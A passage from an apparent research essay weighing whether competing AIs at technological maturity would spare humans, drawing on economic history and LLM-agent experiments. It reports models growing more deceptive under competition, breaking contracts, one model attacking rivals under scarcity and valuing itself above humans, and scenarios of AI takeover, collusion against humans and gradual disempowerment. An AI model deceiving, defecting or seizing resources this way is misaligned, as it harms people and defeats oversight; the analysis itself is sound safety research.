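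One of his readers added that the results also depend on what people want. A researcher with a secure job may make a discovery if she loves science, or play video games if she doesn't. Likewise, a rich AI would spend its slack on humans only if it cared about them.

### Poor peasants and rich landlords

Human history is the best place to check the claim that a surplus can survive when workers have nothing to spare. The economists Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated inequality in various pre-industrial societies and compared it with the inequality that would have existed if everyone except a tiny elite had lived at subsistence.

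They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0% when everyone has the same income and close to 100% when one person has everything. A poor society cannot get near 100%, because its workers would starve. If average income is *m* and subsistence is *s*, and the elite is very small, the highest possible Gini is

1 − s/m

When average income is twice subsistence, for example, the limit is 50%. The limit equals the share of total income left over after everyone receives a subsistence income.

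| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Estimated Gini | Highest possible Gini | Estimate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, AD 14 | 2.1 | 39% | 53% | 75% |
| Byzantium, about 1000 | 1.8 | 41% | 44% | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 45% | 79% | 57% |

In Byzantium, incomes were almost as unequal as they could be without starvation. About 44% of all income was above subsistence, and the elite took nearly all of it. These figures are rough because they come from lists of social classes and their supposed incomes, not individual tax records, but the general pattern is clear. In the worked economic example, a landowner collected 30% of output while every worker received exactly its upkeep. If the landowner were a negligible part of the population, the Gini coefficient would be 30%, the highest possible in that economy.

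Historically, competition between rulers was expensive but did not use up the entire economic surplus. Elites with armed rivals still paid for palaces, poetry and religious buildings over many centuries. The army took most of the Roman imperial budget, but that budget was only a small part of the economy.

Landlords needed peasants to work their fields, so they had an economic reason not to let them all starve. In a mature AI civilization, AIs could do that work, and their owners would have no economic reason to feed anyone else. Humans who owned land or energy might live like the lords, but those who owned nothing would be worse off than the peasants, because nobody would need their labour.

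The historian Bret Devereaux objects to treating the past as one long Malthusian trap in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on his blog ACOUP. When he says that ordinary people lived better under the Roman Empire than under some other governments, readers reply that it made no difference, because better conditions would only have produced a larger, equally miserable population. He accepts that this follows from Malthus's premises if the process runs long enough, but human societies did not have that long. Agriculture is at most about 20,000 years old, the world's population kept growing throughout that time, and new land or better methods often arrived before a society reached its limit.

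Devereaux calls the gap between what a society can produce and what its people need "headroom". Elites take some of it, but potentially not all. Populations also grew slowly, so they could take centuries to fill the gap. A society that doubled its food supply would need about 700 years to double its population if it grew at 0.1% a year, and an invasion, a plague or a new invention might well come before then.

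He adds that people with the same amount of food can live very differently. Depending on the society, a peasant who eats 3,000 calories a day might have a house with a tiled roof, plenty of pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, or might live in a thatched hut and draw water from a well. A better harvest allows more people to become potters and builders, and some of what they make reaches people outside the elite.

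These are good reasons not to explain every poor society with Malthus, but most of them would not apply to a mature AI civilization. It would have almost no new inventions to make room for growth, and millions of years to fill the room it had. AIs that could double their numbers in a day would fill a gap in one day that took peasants 700 years to fill. The point about comfort is also weaker for AIs, because the energy used to make one AI's life more pleasant could run another AI, whereas a clay pot does not feed another baby. Devereaux's argument about who gets the surplus applies better, because laws and property would still affect how much of it went to people outside the elite.

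### Rich societies with few children

As societies became rich, death rates fell first and populations grew quickly for a while, but then people began having fewer children. This is the strongest historical evidence against Malthus, who was writing near the start of this change in Britain. Devereaux expects the world's population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and says that farmers can already grow enough food for that many. In South Korea, the birth rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third as large as the one before.

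People who can afford more children often choose to spend their money and time on other things. This contradicts the simplest version of the competition view, in which any spare wealth turns into population. It happened without a world government limiting births.

Hanson replies, in a passage he quotes again in a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that averages hide small groups such as the Hutterites "that grow much faster". The Amish, a larger example, number about 400,000 in North America and have been doubling roughly every 20 years. If that continued, they would reach eight billion in a little under 300 years, which is a very short time compared with the future of a mature civilization.

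A projection like this may not come true. Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s, and Amish growth depends partly on cheap farmland, outside customers and the medicine and protection of a rich country. A group might also change its habits as it became a larger part of society. But Hanson's argument requires only one group that keeps growing and keeps most of its children as members. If the Amish started having small families, another group might keep having large ones.

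In the same post, Hanson now says he gave too little thought to how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be. He had earlier concentrated on the strange beliefs that wealth lets people hold. If he is right, present birth rates are evidence that selection is currently weak, not that people have escaped it permanently.

Hanson's point would apply more strongly to AIs, because copying is quick and exact copies would not leave the group as children do. The other plans that lead many people to have small families also might not matter to an AI.

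A couple can have a baby without permission from whoever owns the land they live on, but an AI copy needs hardware and energy from the moment it starts running. If other agents own all the hardware and energy, a group that wants to multiply has to buy, rent or seize what it needs. Secure ownership could therefore stop fast-growing groups from taking over, even without a limit on copying. Human history provides little evidence about this, because parents have rarely had to buy the space and resources for each child before having it.

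### Aid and conservation

On the abundance view, powerful agents will spend a small share of their wealth on others who can do little for them. Rich countries do this to a limited extent. According to the OECD, its main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid in 2024, less than half the United Nations' long-standing target of 0.7%. If an AI captured all of the Sun's output, 0.33% of it would be about seven million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

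Several large donors have since made cuts. In February 2025, the British government announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to fund a larger military budget. Britain could afford both, but voters and politicians did not want higher taxes or more borrowing. This is a mild form of the pressure the competition view describes, in which a threat from rivals leads a government to spend less on outsiders.

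Donors give foreign aid partly to gain influence and trade, so it is an imperfect measure of generosity. Recipients also belong to the same species as donors, and can appeal to them in ways that humans might not be able to appeal to AIs. Still, even reluctant, partly selfish donors give a far larger share of their resources than a technologically mature AI civilization would need to keep humans alive.

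Conservation is a closer comparison, because wild animals cannot vote, trade or fight back. The *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from the UN Environment Programme's conservation monitoring centre and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, says that governments and others protect 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean. Legal protection can make little difference, however. In a 2009 study, the ecologist Lucas Joppa and the economist Alexander Pfaff found that most countries' protected areas were disproportionately on high, steep or remote land that few people would have farmed anyway.

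This fits the abundance view's claim that agents spare others when they sacrifice little by doing so. It also suggests that they may not do so while they would have to sacrifice a lot, as an AI economy still confined to Earth would if it left the planet alone.

Humans have also destroyed species that they could have spared with little sacrifice. Steller's sea cow was a huge, slow relative of the manatee that lived around a few islands in the North Pacific. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741. Fur hunters on their way to richer hunting grounds killed the animals for meat, and the last ones died around 1768. The meat mattered little to Russia as a whole, but the crews were hungry, and sparing the animals would only have left them for the next crew.

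The American bison nearly went extinct. Hunters reduced tens of millions of bison to about a thousand by the late 1880s. The species survived largely because a few ranchers kept small private herds, some of them hoping to make money, and because a small wild herd remained in Yellowstone. A few owners who wanted bison were enough to save them, and one AI that had secure property and wanted humans to survive might likewise be enough to save humans. But the bison had no say in how they would live, and most of the several hundred thousand alive today are livestock raised for meat.

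### Conquered peoples

Colonial history is a harsher test because the people settlers displaced could explain what they needed and often had treaties that promised it. The sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues estimated in 2021 that Indigenous peoples in what is now the United States had lost 98.9% of their historical land. Their present lands also tend to have more extreme heat and less valuable minerals underground.

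A distant government sometimes had less to gain from taking people's land than nearby settlers did. In 1763, Britain banned settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly to avoid expensive wars with the people who lived there. Many colonists ignored the ban because they wanted farms and thought the land was worth the risk.

Tasmania's area is only about 0.2% of the land the British Empire held at its height, so the empire could have left the whole island to its several thousand inhabitants. But the colonists who arrived from 1803 wanted to graze sheep on the grasslands where Aboriginal Tasmanians hunted. After years of violence and disease, officials moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where many more died. Fewer than 50 of those moved were still alive in 1847, although Aboriginal Tasmanians have many descendants today.

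A mature AI civilization could similarly be rich as a whole while some AI at the edge of its territory badly wanted Earth. The civilization might control its frontier better than the British government did, since an AI can send copies of itself instead of settlers with goals of their own. But that would help humans only if the AI in charge wanted to protect them and no independent rival reached them first.

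Legal ownership did not reliably protect people either. Under an 1887 law, the US government divided much of the land that Native American tribes held in common into private plots, and sold much of the rest to outsiders. Many owners later sold their plots or lost them through debt and unpaid taxes. Tribal landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a similar danger, in which humans gradually sell their land and energy to AIs, but in the Native American case the stronger party also rewrote the rules.

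Even concern for nature could lead people to displace those who lived in it. After Congress made Yellowstone a national park in 1872, officials removed the Shoshone because visitors and park managers wanted an uninhabited wilderness. An AI that valued Earth for its forests and oceans might likewise prefer it without eight billion humans.

Two peoples of the Andaman Islands have fared very differently alongside much more powerful states. When Britain established a permanent prison colony on the islands in 1858, the Great Andamanese numbered several thousand. By the 1960s, disease and the loss of their land had reduced them to about 20. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island avoided most contact with outsiders, and perhaps 50 to 200 live there now. They pay no taxes, sell nothing and sometimes kill visitors, yet India, which has over a billion people and one of the world's largest armies,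 forbids anyone to approach the island.

India leaves the people of North Sentinel Island alone. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, or roughly 0.002% of India's territory, a share about 40,000 times larger than the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. India would gain very little by taking the island, and no rival is likely to seize it if India holds back. A mature AI civilization with secure borders might treat humans in the same way. However, Indian officials leave the islanders alone partly because they regard them as people with a right to live as they choose, and an AI would need some similar reason to do the same for us.

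## Experiments with present-day AI agents

The cases of whales, peasants and islanders are only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers can also put language models, the systems behind chatbots, into small artificial economies and watch what they do. Some experiments test whether competition removes values that put an agent at a disadvantage, and others measure how much a model gives up to benefit someone else.

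### Training models to win customers and votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) takes its title from Alexander's essay. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people (all played by another model) chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

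After training, the models won up to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. The table shows how often a third model flagged the models' messages before and after training with the second method.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
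| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Harmful encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most changes were small. The abstract gives relative increases, which look larger, and sometimes pairs results from different models. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen. Qwen also became more deceptive in sales while winning hardly any more customers, so the reward for deception may not explain the whole change.

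El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The sales result held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

This effect may not require rivals. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine recent models without any competing agents. For eight of them, incentives raised deceptive reporting more than any other condition did in tasks that used software tools.

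### Markets that remove the losers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to natural selection than El and Zou's, in which no agent went out of business. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. New agents, with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that ran out of money. The agents never learned how the market paid or how well they were doing.

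One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. The fall in accuracy was therefore caused by selection rather than by a bias in how the instructions changed.

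This supports step 4 of the competition view, because a market that paid nothing for correct answers eliminated them even though no agent intended that. But producing correct answers used a far larger share of an agent's income than sparing Earth would use of a mature AI's. The first agents wrote about 309 tokens to earn 100 units, so a typical agent would have gone bankrupt within five rounds.

A more serious problem for the abundance view is that accuracy fell even though the market charged only for words, because the model needed to write out its working. The growth model included only the resources an AI devotes to humans. If concern for humans depended on some resource-intensive habit, such as checking every plan carefully, selection against the habit could remove the concern too. If the habit were profitable, the same link could help humans by preserving the concern.

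In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had six models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. The client saw only what the bidders claimed, and each agent could revise its instructions after a session. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its instructions, and it lied more often. The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace, but a single revision cannot show that. The models also made false claims from the start, in at least 84% of single-bid sessions where nobody had mentioned deception. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition makes models more effective liars than that it makes honest models lie.

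Agents may also break agreements that would limit competition. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models act as customers and suppliers instructed to maximize their own returns. Much of the models' advantage over a rational baseline came from breaking contracts. Humans who depended on a treaty between AIs would need it to be enforced much better than these contracts were.

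### Why the size of the group matters

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran selection for much longer. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and code them. Some strategies favoured the group and others the individual. A simulated population of 512 users then played the games for 2,000 generations, tending to copy the choices of users who earned more. The team ran each simulation 100 times. In the table, welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

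| Game | Users favouring the group, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The public-good game shows why large groups did worse. A contributor gives up one unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. If everyone else in the larger group contributes, a selfish member earns 2.97 units and a contributor earns 2. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative users, who do so well that others copy them.

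Most experiments on AI agents end long before selection stabilizes, but this experiment ran until the mix of strategies only fluctuated around a steady level. It is good evidence that competition can erode cooperation that takes a third of an agent's income. However, users could choose among only six combinations of model and attitude, and their agents could not negotiate, punish cheats or own property. In the worked economic example, the whole surplus also disappears when nobody owns the land.

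Cooperation did better in other simulations. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which, in each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and passed on advice. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those running GPT-4o. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish agents did badly across 20 runs of a simulated hunter-gatherer society, while helpful ones did well. But those agents could return the help they received, which humans in a mature AI civilization probably could not do.

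### What agents give up for others

A series of experiments uses GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced. Agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution, and the resource collapses if they take too much. Most models in the original tests exhausted the resource, and the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

GovSim tests foresight and coordination more than generosity. In the *Theory of Scene* (2026) version, the pool holds 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles each round. If they take 50 units a round and empty the pool in the twelfth, they harvest 650, compared with 100 if they empty it immediately. Even a group of selfish agents would therefore benefit from restraint, whereas an AI that left Earth alone would not get more resources later by doing so.

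The dictator game is a better measure of giving. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people in earlier studies. When the prompt called it selfish, the model still gave 22.1%, a far larger share than a mature AI would need to give up to spare Earth.

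That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model had no use for the money and lost nothing by giving it away. It had also learned from human writing, where an equal split is a familiar example of fairness. Changing one word of the prompt from "selfish" to "generous" raised its giving to 49.1%. Adjusting its internal activity also changed its choices. In a related game about trusting another player with money, such adjustments raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% or lowered it to 2.8%. A developer, or a long process of selection, might shift an AI's choices in a similar way.

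Other studies find the same instability. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that slight changes in the prompt can change models' decisions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more when the researchers induced sadness, but the sums were only $5 to $15. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched people's moral judgments on 30 familiar scenarios but diverged from them when small changes in wording altered the meaning.

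*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulated world with too little energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Under the same scarcity, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two smaller models never attacked. The reported averages suggest only six trials per condition, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model would attack.

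### Lives, money and diminishing returns

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and inferred from their choices how much they valued each outcome. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It may deny such preferences if asked directly. The choices were hypothetical, so the inferred values might not predict what the model would do with real power.

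The same study is relevant to diminishing returns. It described the value of N units of something as

a × ln(N) + b

This logarithmic curve closely matched GPT-4o's choices about different amounts of wellbeing. If an AI's concern for humans followed the same curve, that would favour the abundance view. But the researchers chose the logarithm in advance and excluded cases that fitted it badly, so the close fit does not show that a logarithm describes the model's values better than other curves.

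*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, as they would be if each extra dollar were worth less to them than the one before. However, adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The choices also concerned percentage returns on a portfolio, so they did not test what a much richer model would do with its wealth.

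*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses a more suitable method. It tests whether a straight line or one of many curves best explains a model's choices. None of these studies measures how much less a model values extra resources for its own goals as it becomes richer.

### A better test

A better experiment on competition would include bystanders who need support but can offer nothing in return. Some agents would start out willing to support them and others unwilling. All the agents would earn income, reinvest it and make copies of themselves, while the researchers varied the share of income that support required. The growth model predicts that, if an economy grew a thousandfold, a generous agent would hold 50% as much as a selfish rival if support took 10% of its income, 93% if it took 1%, and 99.3% if it took 0.1%.

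Researchers could not test a handicap of one billionth directly, because its effect would take too many generations to appear. They could instead check whether generous agents disappear ten times more slowly when support takes a tenth as much income. If so, the abundance view would have good support for a civilization in which helping humans takes almost no resources. If the agents disappeared just as quickly, something besides the direct loss of income would be removing them, perhaps a link like the one between accuracy and token use. That would strongly support the competition view. Researchers could also remove agents at random, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' control, to see whether copying alone was changing the agents' values.

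Distinguishing the effect of a 0.1% handicap from luck would require at least a thousand or so agents, and the handicap would take about 700 generations to halve the ratio of generous agents to others. Willis and colleagues' method of turning strategies into code would make such an experiment affordable, since it would not require calling a language model for every decision. But agents running fixed code could not revise their strategies, so shorter runs with live models would be needed as a check.

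The experiment should also vary the number of rivals, the rate of growth and how easily agents can seize one another's resources. For example, researchers could stop growth halfway through a run. The abundance view predicts that support for bystanders would recover if property were secure. The competition view predicts that support would keep falling, especially with many rivals and easy theft. If support survived under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against the competition view.

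To measure diminishing returns, researchers could give a model computing time that it needs for its own task and let it donate some to people who need it for theirs. They would repeat the experiment with budgets from 100 units to a trillion. Donations that grew in proportion to the budget would support the abundance view, while donations that stayed near zero would suggest the model's own goal had no practical limit. They would also need to vary the wording and include models trained to care about different things, since a single model's polite answer could come from its training on human text.

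## Scenario analysis: whether humans survive until growth ends

A surplus at technological maturity can help humans only if they survive until then. Sparing them takes the largest share of output while industry is still on Earth, which is also when a delay would most harm an AI with rivals. Growth could kill humans a few decades before the civilization became rich enough to support them with a tiny share of its output.

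### Fast growth on a small planet

The month's delay that Christiano expects from keeping Earth livable would make almost no difference to the civilization as a whole. If it delayed only one of two well-matched rivals, the effect would depend on how fast they were growing. If both double their resources every year, the delayed rival has about 6% less than the other. If they double every month, it has half as much, and if they double every 15 days, the pace Hanson has suggested for a future economy, it has a quarter as much.

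In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrialization a much greater and more plausible danger than solar collectors blocking out the Sun. AIs that built as fast as they could would kill many people as a side effect, even if no AI wanted anyone dead.

The earlier limit on extra heat, 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, is about 1,200 terawatts. If humanity's energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about six years and 100 times the limit in less than seven more. An AI that stopped at the limit while its rival kept growing would soon be far behind, unless it could already expand in space. AIs that moved heavy industry off the planet within those first six years might never have to choose between growth and a livable Earth.

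A common objection to Christiano's view is that AIs will spend most of their resources competing with one another, and will remove any trait that slows them down, including a slight concern for humans. He partly agrees, since war between AIs is his main worry. Soares doubts that such wars would last long, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. But an AI with no rivals left could wait a month without risk, so Soares's forecast that it would kill everyone depends on its indifference to humans rather than on time pressure.

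In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the probability of these outcomes, assuming that misaligned AIs have seized power. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and works. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people raises the chance of extinction to about 25%, and he expects about half of all people to die.

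A slight motive to keep humans alive could fail because the AI is impatient or is racing rivals it can't reach an agreement with. Greenblatt also mentions that the AI might never get around to acting on the motive, since large organizations are bad at carrying out tiny goals that need few resources but have nothing to do with the rest of their work.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on the first number, his 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from 68% to 12%.

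### When institutions no longer need people

Humans could also lose out without a war or a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms mostly make money by selling to people who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but the paper suggests that institutions' dependence on people may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

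AI could remove this dependence gradually. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AIs can undersell one that doesn't. As wages fall, firms earn less by making things for people and more by supplying other AIs. The government then collects its taxes from AI companies, so it has less reason to keep workers healthy and educated. Once AIs also staff the police and the army, no human soldiers are left who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

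Fixing one part of this system can weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they then depend on a government that does not need them. The companies can also use their profits to lobby against the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which are funded by sources such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is better evidence about whether humans would keep power than about whether they would survive. Kuwait and Qatar provide their citizens with free health care and well-paid government jobs, while many people in oil-rich Equatorial Guinea are poor. Governments that need little from their people can evidently treat them well or badly. But all three countries still rely on human soldiers and officials, unlike a fully automated state.

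In *relative disempowerment*, humans stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while making fewer of the decisions that matter. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't meet their basic needs, for example because AIs have outbid them for land and energy. Whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment probably depends on when humans lose their economic usefulness. This is likely to happen while industry is still on Earth, when human-owned land and energy would be most valuable to AIs. If it happened after industry had moved into space, few AIs would have much reason to bid for what humans owned.

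Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, and with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The prospect of AI taking everyone's job could therefore cause a political crisis long before AI had done so. This seems right about the early stages, when a general strike can still stop an economy. Resistance would weaken as workers and soldiers became unnecessary, so it would have to succeed early.

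*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that catastrophes of this kind are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. It suggests that society could deal with the problems as they appear. It also points out that AIs with good values might make better decisions than people, and that handing decisions to them could increase people's effective control.

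Much of this disagreement is about whether people would keep their power if everyone had a loyal AI managing their property and speaking for their interests. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* interprets Kulveit and colleagues as saying that people would still lose power, and disagrees. A loyal AI could warn its owner in time and vote her shares sensibly, but it could not make her labour worth the cost of her food, and it would be at a disadvantage if it had to consult her while its rivals acted immediately.

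Humans could lose some influence even earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If the AI's suggestions changed the values guiding a team's work, and such teams outproduced people working without AI, the economy could drift away from human values while every team still included a human.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest taxing AI income, limiting what AIs may own and developing AI delegates to represent people. They expect legal limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit prevents firms from creating, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that enforce it may fall behind those that don't.

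### Automated firms that no one controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competing companies could reach the same end. Managers buy software that recommends business decisions, then let it run their staff directly. Companies that automate make deals faster and take business from those that don't. Eventually the automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing can get everything they need from one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web".

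The workers the companies replace receive generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy very cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

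Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of falling behind, but the ending is the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, a company that refused to automate would lose its customers without slowing the others down. Critch concludes that giving individual AIs better goals is not enough, and that someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

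In his fastest version, each factory builds five more a day. If each factory covered a hectare and none ran short of materials, a single factory would multiply to cover all of Earth's land in about 13 days.

Running out of oxygen is the least plausible part of the scenario. Burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so people would run short of farmland, fresh water or cool air long before they ran short of oxygen.

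A more serious objection is that automation need not separate a company from its owners. A company whose AI served its human shareholders could automate just as fully and trade with the same partners, and its shareholders would not want an uninhabitable planet. But each company would get all the profit from its own expansion and cause only a small part of the heating. To keep the planet habitable, even perfectly loyal AIs would therefore need a rule that applied to every company.

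Governments have agreed on such rules before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Limiting heat would be harder, because every machine gives off heat, whereas industry soon had affordable substitutes for those chemicals.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a later estimate by Critch, who gives a 50% chance, in addition to the other dangers from AI, that humans will gradually give up control and go extinct as a result. He puts most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. If he is right, humans would die out long before the AI economy was mature. Both this estimate and the guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than other disasters are personal judgments rather than outputs of a model.

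### What could carry humans through

Humans own nearly everything today, and in the worked economic example a human could live on less than 1% of the land. During the race, courts and police increasingly run by AIs would have to protect that ownership. AI owners would have some reason to respect human titles, because a law that allowed them to rob humans might also allow other AIs to rob them. But a legal system can protect one group of owners and not another, as it did when the United States broke up tribal lands.

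Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich, which is all that human survival would require. But their country kept protecting their estates, and humans would need the AIs to protect their property in the same way.

Owning a farm also does not stop a neighbour's factories from heating the air above it. Property could therefore keep humans alive during the race only if heating of the whole planet were also limited. After growth ends, shares in companies that expand into space would be more useful than land on Earth, since nobody yet owns most of what will be valuable then.

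**Agreements among AIs.** Rivals that could make binding commitments might agree to such a limit, since nobody would fall behind if everyone obeyed it. They could enforce the agreement themselves, because satellites can detect waste heat much more easily than inspectors can find hidden weapons. The agreement would be even easier to keep at maturity, when hardly anyone would gain by breaking it.

The AIs might learn to make trustworthy promises too late, after they were powerful enough to ruin the climate. Their agreements might also leave humans out. In Critch's fastest story, the owners of the three largest groups of factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth among themselves, with no share for people. A commenter on Soares's post likewise expects rival AIs to cooperate against humans, much as colonial powers conquered other peoples while fighting one another. At least one party to the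 agreement would have to care enough to ask for the limit.

**A protected reserve.** An AI could save some humans without saving Earth. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a slight motive to save humans might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. Growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of light, and lamps would need perhaps 20 kilowatts of electricity to produce it. A shelter for a million people would need about 20 gigawatts for food, roughly 0.1% of the energy humanity uses now. A shelter for all 8 billion would need 160 terawatts, about nine times what humanity uses.

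An AI that controlled most of the world's industry could build the small shelter at the very start of the race and, by the earlier growth model, finish with only about 0.1% less than a rival that built none. With a million survivors, 7,999 out of every 8,000 people alive today would have died. At 1% growth a year, the survivors would still have 8 billion descendants in about 900 years, if they had the room.

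The reserve would last only as long as its owner existed and wanted to keep it. Several reserves with different owners would be safer. At technological maturity, maintaining the reserves would take a negligible share of anyone's income, but nothing would oblige the owners to let the inhabitants leave or give them more space.

**Stored records.** On the earlier estimate, records of everyone's brain would fit into about 130 grams of diamond. They would need no food, and an AI could hide copies where no war would reach them, so they would be the easiest form of survival to protect during the race. Making the records is harder. If a machine took a day to scan one brain, a million machines would need about 22 years to scan everyone, which may be too long. An AI could freeze people's brains first and scan them later.

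People who exist only as stored records would have the least protection at technological maturity, because they couldn't object or bargain. They would be restored only if someone wanted to restore them, and whoever did so could alter them first. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person would accept it on reflection, so by that standard even a successful restoration would not count as survival for everyone.

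### Four sequences

The table compares four ways in which slack and human survival could fit together.

| Sequence | What has to be true during growth | What has to be true at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Slack throughout | One AI or a stable alliance leads from early on, or all rivals obey the same limit on heating Earth | Owners are secure, and at least one cares about humans |
| Slack lost, then regained with humans alive | Rivals race hard, but Earth stays habitable or someone keeps a reserve | Owners are secure, and at least one still cares about humans |
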